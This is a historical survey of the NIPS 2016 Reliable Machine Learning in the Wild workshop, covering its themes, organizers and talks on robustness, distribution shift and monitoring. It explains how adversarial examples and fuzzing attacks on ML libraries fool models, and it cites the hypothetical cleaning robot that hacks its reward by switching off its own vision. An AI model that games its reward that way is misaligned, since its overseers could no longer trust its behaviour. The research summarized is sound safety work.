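# The Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild Workshop at NIPS 2016

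## How the workshop came about and what it set out to do

Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild was a one-day research workshop held in Barcelona on Friday 9 December 2016 as part of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS). Its subject was how learning systems behave outside the laboratory, in particular when a system that has worked well will keep working and how to build one that does. It was the second workshop of that name. The first was held in New York in June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and a third at ICML in August 2017.

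In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model does well on a collection of examples. During deployment, people use the trained model on inputs that nobody has checked. A spam filter, for example, trains on old emails that people have sorted into wanted and unwanted, then sorts new mail in deployment. It will probably work well if the new mail looks much like the old emails. The workshop was mostly about what happens when the inputs in deployment differ from the training examples.

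*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem of a model that trains on data from one distribution, p₀, and then receives data from another, p*. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. Designers usually have plenty of examples from p₀ with the right answers attached, and few or none from p*. The paper's goal is for the model to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. Some of the researchers had trained speech recognizers and seen them make errors on unfamiliar speech with high confidence.

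Some work at the workshop concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The usual example is a program that learns to play a video game from the score alone. In reinforcement learning, a designer can also go wrong by writing a reward function that leaves out something people care about.

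### The day in Barcelona

The workshop's organizers were Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and David Duvenaud of Toronto. The call for papers, Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, went out to a machine learning mailing list on 13 September with a deadline of 1 November. It invited researchers from human-robot interaction, security, causal inference and multi-agent systems to help build what the organizers called "reliability engineering for machine learning systems". They gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples of high-stakes applications.

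NIPS (2016) listed 28 workshops for that Friday and gave this one Room 113. The timetable comes from a workshop book dated 7 December, two days before the event. The book includes a warning that organizers make last-minute changes, so the day itself may have differed. Steinhardt was to open at 8:40. Seven half-hour talks and five quarter-hour talks were to follow, with three rounds of poster spotlights (very short presentations that advertise posters) between them and a 45-minute poster session in the afternoon. The book doesn't mark which speakers were invited and which were chosen from submissions, but the conference website labels two of the half-hour slots, Dragan's *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016) and Tygar's (2016), as invited talks. The half-hour talks were therefore probably the invited ones, and the quarter-hour talks the ones chosen from submissions.

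The last item, at five o'clock, was a panel on the question *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?* Neither the book nor the website lists the panellists.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, co-sponsored the workshop. CSER counted 29 papers there and described them all as AI safety papers, though it is unclear whether that count includes the contributed talks. The sponsor's label is generous, because the timetable included a debugging tool for a software library and a checklist for production systems, which many engineers would call good practice.

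No full list of the 29 has been found. The book gives no poster titles, and the website's entries for the spotlight rounds, such as NeurIPS's *Poster Spotlights I* (2016), contain only headings. The organizers' separate site for the workshop no longer opens. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, a round-up for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, named three papers from the workshop, all on reinforcement learning or on how agents learn human preferences. Krakovna picked them for their relevance to long-term safety, so they are not a representative sample. The round-up also put attendance at the conference at almost 6,000 and singled out this workshop, among the events with safety content, as one that "also covered long-term problems".

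The workshop's funding is just as hard to trace. Steinhardt thanked three sponsors: CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker. The call gives no amounts. Open Philanthropy publishes small grants of this kind, including $6,771 to Stanford for a different NIPS workshop, on machine learning and computer security, but no entry for the Reliable Machine Learning workshop has been found.

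In May 2017, five months after the workshop in Barcelona, Open Philanthropy awarded a much larger grant, which was for research rather than the event. *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) records $1,337,600 over four years for work by Liang and three graduate students. Liang's proposed topics included robustness to attacks and models that can detect the limits of their knowledge, both of which would have fitted the workshop's call. One of the grant's stated aims was to establish AI safety as a field of research. CSER gave a similar reason for backing the workshops, which it believed embedded safety in the wider field and gave people somewhere to publish.

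### The themes

The organizers grouped their subject under a few headings that changed from one edition to the next, though five appeared in more than one edition.

A robust system keeps giving good answers when its inputs are new, damaged, or chosen to make it fail. For example, a robust spam filter still catches a message when the sender spells "free" with a 3. The organizers also included robustness to corrupted training data and to model misspecification, where no setting of a model's parameters matches the process that produced the data.

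Awareness is a system's ability to detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation. In a loud bar, a dictation app with awareness asks the speaker to repeat a sentence, where an ordinary app would present a guess as certain. Awareness also includes calibration. A weather forecast is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days with a 70% forecast.

In the next step, adaptation, the system changes to suit its new circumstances. A route planner adapts if it learns that a new bridge has moved the morning traffic jam. The organizers were most interested in large changes, where the new data barely overlap with the old.

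Value learning means having a system infer what people want, instead of giving it a fixed objective. For example, a music player might work out that a family likes quiet music at dinner from the songs they skip.

Monitoring is about whether the people in charge of a large system can follow what it is doing and step in. For example, a bank that charts how many card payments its fraud detector blocks each day will see a sudden jump and can have someone investigate.

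| Text | Robustness | Awareness | Adaptation | Value learning | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2016, call and programme | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| NIPS 2016, September call | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NIPS 2016, official abstract | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ICML 2017, abstract | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The changes were smaller than they look in the table. An earlier call for papers, dated 5 April and written for the New York edition (Steinhardt, 2016), had no heading for awareness, but one of the questions under robustness was how to spot bad inputs and respond conservatively. A question under adaptation was how an agent should act when it is uncertain about its loss function, the rule that scores its mistakes. By September, the first question had become a separate theme and the second had become part of value learning.

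The September call for papers listed five themes, but *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the abstract on the NIPS website, lists only four, leaving out value learning. The printed book has the same four. The abstract is undated, but conferences generally pick their workshops before the organizers call for papers, so the four-theme version may well be older. In that case, the organizers added value learning in September and never updated the abstract. Nobody seems to have explained the difference publicly. Value learning stayed on the programme, as the title of Dragan's talk shows, and the abstract still touches on it by including new "situations or objectives" under adaptation.

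The 2017 abstract, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, similarly cut the themes to robustness, awareness and adaptation, and reduced monitoring to part of a general remark about the human factors that affect any use of AI. The final call for papers, ICML (2017), had questions under seven headings, which still included monitoring and value learning. Value learning was renamed "value alignment", but its three questions were unchanged from the year before. The two new headings were human factors and reward hacking, where a system collects high reward in a way its designer never intended. The calls for papers suggest that interest in what people want from machines was growing, although the abstracts alone suggest it was declining.

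### Who ran it

ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists six organizers for the first edition, held in New York on 23 June at the Marriott hotel in Times Square. Three of them, Steinhardt, Liang and Weller, also organized the second edition in Barcelona, where Hadfield-Menell and Duvenaud joined them. The other three organized only the first. They were Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of very advanced AI. For the third edition, Weller (2017) copied in Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and a newcomer, Smitha Milli of Berkeley, on *CfP*, and ICML (2017) lists the same four as organizers. Only Steinhardt and Weller organized all three editions.

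MIRI was part of the first team, although its work was some distance from mainstream machine learning. Amodei and colleagues described that work as more philosophical than their own and noted that MIRI had not yet concentrated much on modern learning systems. The wording of the calls changed along with the team. In April the stated aim was for AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the title of a 2015 open letter on research priorities for AI. The September call dropped the phrase and referred to assurances of reliability as systems gain autonomy and complexity. There is little evidence that this was a retreat from long-term concerns or a way to make the workshop more palatable to engineers. No organizer gave a reason for the change of team, the September call also introduced value learning, and two of the three sponsors were dedicated to thinking about the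 long-term future.

### The link with Concrete Problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, the same month as the first workshop. Its six authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and they argued that one can discuss accidents usefully without bringing in superintelligent machines. An imaginary robot that cleans offices illustrates the five problems:

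- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for an office free of visible mess may switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should bin a stray sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone, even though it can only rarely ask people whether something is theirs.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
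- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that served the robot well in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the objective is right but checking it often would take too many resources. The last two problems come from the learning process.

The workshop's topics partly overlap with the five problems, but the NIPS abstract names only distributional shift. The abstract's account of robustness begins with adversaries, while Amodei and colleagues treated attacks by malicious people as part of security, a neighbouring subject that they supported but mostly left to others.

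Three documented links connect the paper with the workshops. Steinhardt co-wrote the paper and co-organized the workshops. The paper also cites a contribution to the New York workshop, by Shalini Ghosh and colleagues, as an example of model repair, in which engineers alter a finished model so that certain safety properties hold. Its acknowledgements include many people thanked for helpful discussions and comments, among them Hadfield-Menell, who went on to organize the Barcelona workshop; Taylor, an organizer in New York; and Ian Goodfellow, who spoke in Barcelona. The circle was small in any case. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* lists Christiano as a speaker alongside Dietterich, Taylor and Critch.

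These connections do not make the workshop an offshoot of the paper. Steinhardt sent out the first call on 5 April, about two months before the paper appeared, and it already covered robustness, adaptation and monitoring. The September call for Barcelona does not cite the paper either. A likelier common source, if they have one, is an essay on short-term and long-term safety challenges that Steinhardt put online in June 2015. It was one of two sets of informal writings that Amodei and colleagues credited with inspiring parts of their text. It is more plausible that the paper influenced the third workshop, in 2017, because the call for that workshop included a heading on reward hacking, which has its own section in the paper.

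## Making predictions hold up against attackers and changed data

Several talks in Barcelona covered robustness, the first of the organizers' themes. Some dealt with attackers who deliberately alter a system's inputs, and others with data that change without malicious intent.

### A game with a fixed list of moves

Yishay Mansour's 10:30 talk is the only one with an abstract in the NIPS workshop book. The abstract, which NeurIPS also put online as *Robust Learning and Inference*, describes a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain. A predictor tries to infer a fact about the world from observations, and an adversary tries to make the predictor wrong by altering those observations with one of a finite set of modification rules. The adversary has to choose a rule in advance in one version of the game, but sees the true observations first in the other.

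Suppose three sensors report whether a parking space is free. Each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a predictor gives the majority answer. If nobody interferes, the predictor is right when all three sensors are right (72.9% of the time) or when exactly two are (24.3%), for a total of 97.2%.

If the adversary can flip one sensor's reading but has to choose the sensor in advance, that sensor will be right only 10% of the time. The predictor succeeds when both of the other sensors are right (81%), or when just one of them is and the flipped sensor is also right (1.8%), for a total of 82.8%. An adversary who sees the readings first can make the majority wrong whenever exactly two sensors are right, by flipping one of those two. The predictor then succeeds only when all three sensors are right, which is 72.9% of the time. If the space is free half the time, no other way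 of combining the readings does better against either adversary.

An adversary who must choose in advance has four options: flip the first, second or third sensor, or leave them all alone. An adversary who sees the readings can choose separately for each of the eight possible sets of readings, which gives 4⁸, or 65,536, strategies. Feige, Mansour and Schapire studied this stronger adversary in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (2015). In their example, a company awards bonuses based on employees' records, and a manager can round the reported hours up or down to favour friends.

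Suppose an employee who worked 38 hours deserves a bonus and one who worked 36 doesn't, but the manager can change both records to 37. A program that sees only the altered records has to treat the two employees alike, so it will get one of them wrong. Feige and colleagues drew a graph with a line between every such pair of cases. The predictor's best policy is to get wrong the set of cases that touches every line and occurs least often, called a minimum vertex cover.

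The graph can be enormous. Three yes-or-no sensors have eight possible sets of readings, but a hundred sensors have more than 10³⁰. *Robust inference and local algorithms* (2015), a survey of this research, explains that an efficient program can't look at every possible input. It has to use local algorithms, which work out the answer for one input by inspecting a tiny part of the rest.

That method assumes the predictor can look up the right answer for any unaltered record. Feige and colleagues also considered a predictor that must learn from a sample of clean examples and then face altered ones. Their algorithm lists every alteration the adversary could make to each example and gives them all equal weight. It finds the hypothesis (a candidate prediction rule) with the smallest weighted error, raises the weight of each alteration that fooled it, and searches again. After many rounds, the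 average of these hypotheses is close to the best that any predictor of this kind can do against the adversary. The search in each round is ordinary training, so engineers could in principle use existing methods for it.

With 1,000 examples, four possible versions of each and a tolerance of five percentage points, the theorem requires about 2.2 million rounds of training. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real problems may need far fewer. The original analysis covered only a finite set of hypotheses. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) extended it to infinite sets, as long as their VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns they can fit, is limited.

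A more serious limitation in practice is that the predictor needs a complete list of the changes the adversary might make. Mansour's adversary can change every example, but only in ways on that list, whereas older theories of malicious noise let an adversary change a small fraction of the examples in any way.

### Adversarial examples

With photographs, there are far too many possible changes to check, because an attacker can alter every pixel a little. Goodfellow, a research scientist at OpenAI, spoke about such attacks in his afternoon talk, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong.

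Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had introduced a cheap way of making them, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y the right answer and θ the model's parameters. J is the cost, a number that is high when the model does badly and that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the cost, and by how much. The sign function keeps only the direction. The attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the cost. Computing the gradient is quick, since training uses almost the same calculation.

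Changes too small to see can have a large effect, and the reason is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01. Each change moves the total by only 0.001, but the attacker chooses them all to move it in the same direction, so together they move it by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by about 0.1. In general, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays the same size.

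Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Engineers prefer networks that behave this way because they are easier to train. The success of such a simple attack supports Goodfellow's explanation. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were fairly large (a quarter of the range from black to white), though people could still read the digits. On a photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel, too small to see, altered a much larger network's answer.

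### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training defends a model against attacks by training it on images altered to fool it. At each step, the program makes a copy of each training image, altered to fool the current model. It keeps the original label, so an altered 3 still counts as a 3. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of the loss on the original images and the loss on the altered copies. The program has to keep making new copies because changes that fooled an earlier version of the model may no longer work.

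This is close to Mansour's game, and Goodfellow and colleagues also described it as learning to play a game. But their program quickly estimates the adversary's worst move instead of searching through all the possible moves, so it isn't guaranteed to find the worst one.

This simple method cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates on attacked digits of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants. This fits the explanation that random changes cancel out.

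The model still misclassified 17.9% of the attacked digits, and its average confidence in those mistakes was 81.4%. A system that asks a person for help when it is unsure would therefore have let many of them through. The model had also trained on the same kind of attack, and a real attacker can use a different one.

An attacker doesn't need access to a model to fool it, because adversarial examples made with one model can also fool another. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples with the adversarially trained network, the original network got 40.9% of them wrong. The adversarially trained network got 19.6% wrong when the examples were made with the original. Goodfellow gave a lecture with the same title as the workshop talk at Berkeley on 5 October 2016, two months before the workshop. His slides for it describe an attack in which the attacker trains a substitute to imitate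 the target, makes adversarial examples against the substitute, and uses them on the target. According to the slides, practical attacks had already fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

The same slides list a dozen failed defences, including adding noise, combining several models, and cleaning up the image with a second network. They describe adversarially trained networks as the most successful machine learning models against adversarial examples, but one slide is titled "Weaknesses Persist", and the conclusions begin with "Attacking is easy" and "Defending is difficult". For another talk of the same name, at Stanford the following January, Goodfellow described adversarial training as "a partially effective defense strategy". He probably said much the same at the workshop.

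Doug Tygar, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, spoke just before Goodfellow. The programme and Tygar's page on the conference website give only the speaker's name in place of a talk title. The talk after Goodfellow's was about software bugs that attackers can exploit, so the schedule suggests that Tygar also spoke about security.

### How far the defence has come

Ten years after the workshop, adversarial training works better but still lowers accuracy considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for three sets of images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3%) in the CIFAR sets, and by up to half as much in ImageNet.

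| Images | Models | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Points lost against an ordinary model of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of ordinary images right. The 2014 improvement on handwritten digits, which came with no trade-off, was therefore a poor guide to results on photographs. Only two of the robust models beat the ordinary model Bunzel matched them with, both by less than half a percentage point. The comparison is weakened because about half of the matches use a related design as a stand-in and the CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024. The gap in accuracy has narrowed over time, so newer models may do better.

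These scores also depend on the attacker staying within the limit on each pixel. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training against one type of attack doesn't carry over to others, and that it scales poorly to large models. Most of the alternatives have done worse. One team tested thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them. Certified defences are proven to resist any change below a certain size, but that size is typically smaller than a person could notice.

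*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of language models, is even more pessimistic. It argues that progress was slow even on the toy problem of small changes to an input, and that language models have made the problem harder to define, solve and evaluate. Everyone agrees on the right label for a picture of a cat and can measure how much an attacker has changed the picture. A chatbot has no single task, so researchers first have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. The image results only partly support the claim that progress was slow, since 75% accuracy under attack is well above where the field started.

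### When the data change by themselves

A model's inputs can also change without an attacker. In the simplest case, covariate shift, some kinds of input become more or less common, but the right answer for each input stays the same. Let p₀ again describe the training data and p* the data in use, and let p(y|x) be the probability of answer y given input x. Under covariate shift, p₀(x) and p*(x) differ, but p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x).

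The makers of a pedestrian detector for cars might test it on 1,000 labelled pictures, 800 taken by day and 200 by night. If it gets 2% of the day pictures and 20% of the night pictures wrong, it makes 16 and 40 errors, an overall error rate of 5.6%. But if customers do half their driving at night, the error rate in use is the average of 2% and 20%, or 11%, almost twice what the makers measured.

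Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each picture p*(x)/p₀(x) times. Day pictures make up 50% of use and 80% of the data, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Each night picture gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 16 day errors now count as 10 and the 40 night errors as 100, so the corrected error rate is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%. The makers can use the same weights during training, so that errors on night pictures count for more. They need a good estimate of how often each kind of picture occurs in customers' cars, but no labels for those pictures.

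The method breaks down when the two distributions are far apart. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures were taken at night, each would have a weight of 50, and a single mistake on one of them would add five percentage points to the estimate. The makers would expect about two such mistakes but could easily get one or four by chance, so the estimate would have very high variance. With no night pictures at all, the method can't work because there are none to weight.

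Amodei and colleagues raised this problem in Concrete Problems, but they thought a second one mattered more for safety, which is that covariate shift is a strong assumption. Nobody can test it without labelled data from deployment, and that data is missing. Suppose a dim shape at the roadside was usually a rubbish bin in the city streets where the makers took their pictures, but is usually a person on the country roads where customers drive. The right answer for the same picture has changed, so the weights are now misleading, and nothing in the calculation shows this.

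One alternative in Concrete Problems is to estimate a model's error rate without labels, by making an assumption about its errors. For example, suppose two yes-or-no detectors are equally accurate, make mistakes independently and disagree on 18% of pictures. If they are right more often than not, each must be wrong about 10% of the time. This method could work even after a very large change in the data. However, the assumption that mistakes are independent is also untested, and it could fail if fog made both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

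Anqi Liu's 15-minute talk, *Robust Covariate Shift Classification Using Multiple Feature Views*, uses a different approach that again involves an adversary. In this minimax method, the predictor assigns a probability to each answer, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the true answers to make those probabilities score as badly as possible. The adversary's choices must agree with certain averages measured on the training data. These averages tightly restrict the adversary's choices for inputs that resemble many training examples, so the predictor can be confident there. For unfamiliar inputs, the adversary can choose almost anything, and the safest prediction is close to fifty-fifty.

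This deals with the explosive weights, since a shortage of night pictures now leads to cautious answers at night instead of wild estimates. It still relies on the relation between input and answer staying the same. It can also be too cautious, because almost any new picture is unfamiliar in some way if the program uses enough details. The "multiple feature views" in Liu's title are presumably meant to fix this. A night picture may have unfamiliar colours but familiar outlines, and a program that handles the two separately can still use the outlines.

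### Causes and selfish experts

Jennifer Hill spoke about causal inference, where a different kind of data is missing. To find out whether a drug helped a patient, a researcher would need to know how the same patient would have done without it. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't can mislead, since the first group may have been sicker to begin with.

Hill reported on a competition between automated methods and "do-it-yourself" analyses, in which a person makes the choices. Its organizers simulated the outcomes, so they could score every entry against the true effect of the treatment, which is unknown in real studies. The most consistent result was that methods did better if they could fit complicated relations between people's characteristics and their outcomes. A method that works well on simulated data may do worse on real patients, particularly if the records lack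 an important characteristic.

Okke Schrijvers's *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* was about experts who misreport their beliefs to gain influence. Many prediction programs combine the forecasts of several experts and give more weight to those with a better record, so an expert who wants influence may have a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and the program penalizes the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 1, meaning certain rain, has an expected penalty of only 0.3, so the forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. If the program squares the distance, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest forecast and still 0.3 for the exaggerated one, which makes honesty the better choice. The designer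 can therefore prevent this kind of lying by choosing the right penalty, although that is awkward if the designer cares about the unsquared distance.

### Consistency on easy questions

Today's language models often fail in a more ordinary way. They answer a question correctly once, then get the same question or a slightly different version wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this by repeatedly testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

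The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only about 89% of the time. Even the expected part matters to anyone who wants to run the same task thousands of times without checking the results.

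The questions are also harder for the models than a random selection of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The failures still indicate where the models struggle. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

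## Testing and monitoring systems in use

Engineers can't find every failure before release, so they also need to notice when a system in use starts to go wrong. The workshop's closing panel was on reliability in practice, but there is no known account of what the panellists said. Several of the day's talks were also about this topic, and there are papers on the work presented in most of them.

### A score for production systems

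Programmers test ordinary software by checking that each part gives the result they intended. This is harder with a learned model, because nobody has specified what it should do with every input. Its behaviour can also change when the data change, even if the code stays the same.

In *What's your ML Test Score?*, a contributed talk, D. Sculley of Google presented a list of tests for such systems. Breck, Cai and colleagues (2016), with Sculley among them, described the tests in a short workshop paper of the same name. A longer version, *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), followed a year later. Both versions have 28 tests, seven in each of four areas:

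- Data: checks on the inputs. A simple one is that an adult's recorded height should be between one and ten feet. Another is that private information stays protected at every step, not just where the company first stores it.
- Model: checks that the model is good enough and no more complicated than it needs to be. These include its accuracy for each important group of users, because a 1% overall gain can hide a 50% drop in one country.
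- Infrastructure: checks on the software that trains the model and puts it to use. For example, engineers should try a new model on a small share of live traffic before giving it the rest, and should practise going back to the old one.
- Monitoring: checks that continue after launch, such as alarms for unusual inputs, slow responses and falling accuracy.

In the 2017 version, a team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the written results, or a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each of the four areas is worth up to seven points, and the final score is the lowest area total.

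Suppose a bike-share company uses a model to predict how many bikes each station will need the next morning. The company has worked hard on everything except monitoring.

| Area | Automatic tests | Tests by hand | Missing tests | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Model | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Infrastructure | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The average of about 3.9 would put the system in a band that Breck and colleagues consider appropriate for mission-critical systems, but the final score of 0.5 puts it in the band for systems that may have serious holes in their reliability.

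The lower score is more useful. Suppose the company's weather service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit after launch. A temperature of 5 degrees now arrives as 41, the model predicts heatwave demand, and the company delivers too many bikes. Tests before launch can't reveal a later change. Even an alarm for impossible temperatures would miss it, because 41 degrees Celsius is possible. The company would need to hear about the switch from the weather service or notice that its predictions had got worse, and both are monitoring tests.

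Automating two more monitoring tests would raise the company's score to 2.5, or "reasonably tested", while automating all the data tests would leave it at 0.5. Breck and colleagues acknowledged that an individual's work may therefore not affect the final score. They also wrote that adding any test will raise the score, which can't be true if the score depends only on the weakest area.

A bigger weakness is that every test counts equally. A team could score six in every area, which is in the top band, without checking for training/serving skew, where the software calculates an input one way during training and another way in use. For example, the bike company's training data might count each day's trips up to midnight, while the live system counts them only up to 10 p.m., when the prediction is due. The live counts would always be a little too low. Breck and colleagues called the check for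 skew perhaps the most important of the 28 tests and the one that teams ran least.

The workshop version gave one point for a test run by hand and two for an automated one, so the bike company would have scored 1. It is mostly a list of tests with brief explanations. The 2017 version added advice on how to run the tests and evidence from interviews with 36 teams at Google. No test was used by more than 80% of the teams, but most tests were used at least partly by at least half of them.

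The interviews also turned up problems that the teams had missed. One team had no tests for a thousand-line file that prepared the model's inputs. Another ran a worldwide service but could not detect bad predictions in a single country. A team that worked with speech was confident that its system couldn't be biased, because it only handled sound waves ("we just get vectors of numbers"). The interviewers then asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the team agreed that it had more to do.

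This is good evidence that the list helps people find gaps. It is weaker evidence for the score, because Breck and colleagues didn't measure whether systems with higher scores failed less often. They set the score bands by comparing scores with their general impressions of systems inside Google.

### Rules from experience

Martin Zinkevich, also of Google, gave an invited talk, *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016). The 2017 paper on the ML Test Score cites this talk when it refers to Zinkevich's written rules. The current web version, *Rules of Machine Learning*, has 43 rules. It is undated, so it may differ from the talk. Its general advice is that most problems people face in machine learning are engineering problems.

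Rule 10 is to watch for silent failures. If a data table stops updating, an ordinary program may crash, but a learning system usually adjusts and slowly gets worse. Google's app store once used a table that was six months out of date. Refreshing the table alone raised the app install rate by 2%.

To deal with skew, Rule 29 says that engineers should save the inputs the live system used and train the next model on those, instead of recalculating them later. The bike company would then train on the same ten o'clock counts that it uses for its predictions. When YouTube's home page team made this change, quality improved significantly and the code became simpler.

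Rule 34 is for filters. If a spam filter blocks a message that someone wanted, that person never sees it and can't report the error. Zinkevich recommends letting a random 1% of all messages through unfiltered and learning from what people do with them. A filter that used to block 75% of spam will still block at least 74%, so collecting reliable data this way lets little extra spam through.

Sculley's other contributed talk, *TensorFlow Debugger* (2016), was about finding the cause of a problem after someone notices it. TensorFlow is Google's free software library for building models, which it represents as networks of calculations. At the time, a programmer who ran such a network normally saw only the final result. *TensorFlow Debugger*, by Cai, Breck and colleagues, described a tool that copies the intermediate results for inspection. If one of thousands of steps divides by zero, for instance,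 the bad value spreads through later steps and can ruin the training. The debugger can pause at the first run with a bad value and show which step produced it.

### Bugs that produce wrong answers

Most teams also depend on other people's software to open files and do the arithmetic. Octavian Suciu's talk was about attacks that exploit programming errors in this software, unlike adversarial examples, which exploit what a model has learned. Suciu and five others at the University of Maryland wrote up the work in *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017).

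Security researchers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and recording which ones make it crash. Fuzzing tools are good at detecting crashes, but they can't detect wrong answers. If a program reports no face in a photograph of a face, the tool won't flag the error because the program ran normally.

Stevens and colleagues worked around this by turning wrong answers into crashes. They started with a picture in which the program correctly found a face, and added a check that crashed the program if it stopped finding one. They also hid crashes caused by files the program couldn't open, so that these wouldn't interfere with the search. An ordinary fuzzing tool could then search for wrong answers without modification.

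After 10.1 million variations, the tool produced a picture that other software still showed clearly as a face. OpenCV, a popular computer vision library, displayed it incorrectly and found no face. The method worked in all five trials. Adversarial training would help little against this attack, because the software had already damaged the picture before the face detector received it.

The team found seven bugs in four open-source packages: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur (a tool that groups malicious programs by their behaviour), one in the machine learning library Scikit-learn and one in libarchive, which opens compressed files. They exploited six of them. One of the Malheur bugs would have let an attacker change the data on files that other people had submitted, which an adversarial example cannot do.

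Three of the bugs received numbers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. All three could let an attacker crash the program or run code on the victim's computer. The bugs that only led to wrong answers received none, and the software's maintainers declined to fix many of them. That is reasonable if a wrong answer is only a nuisance, but if a security camera relies on the software to recognize intruders, a wrong answer may let one go undetected.

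The altered face was also harder to guard against than the pictures that crashed OpenCV. Checking that another program could open each picture stopped all but 7 of the 3,197 that caused crashes, but the altered face passed because it was a valid file. The seven bugs show that the usual way of reporting vulnerabilities could overlook such errors, but they come from too few packages to establish how common the errors are.

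### A system with a written specification

Another invited talk, Kochenderfer's *Building and Validating the AI behind the Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance System* (2016), was about ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Only the title of the talk is on record, but the system's approach is well known.

The designers of ACAS X specified in advance how aircraft are likely to move, what advice the system can give and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then worked backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest to find the best advice for each situation, and stored the results in a table that the system uses in flight.

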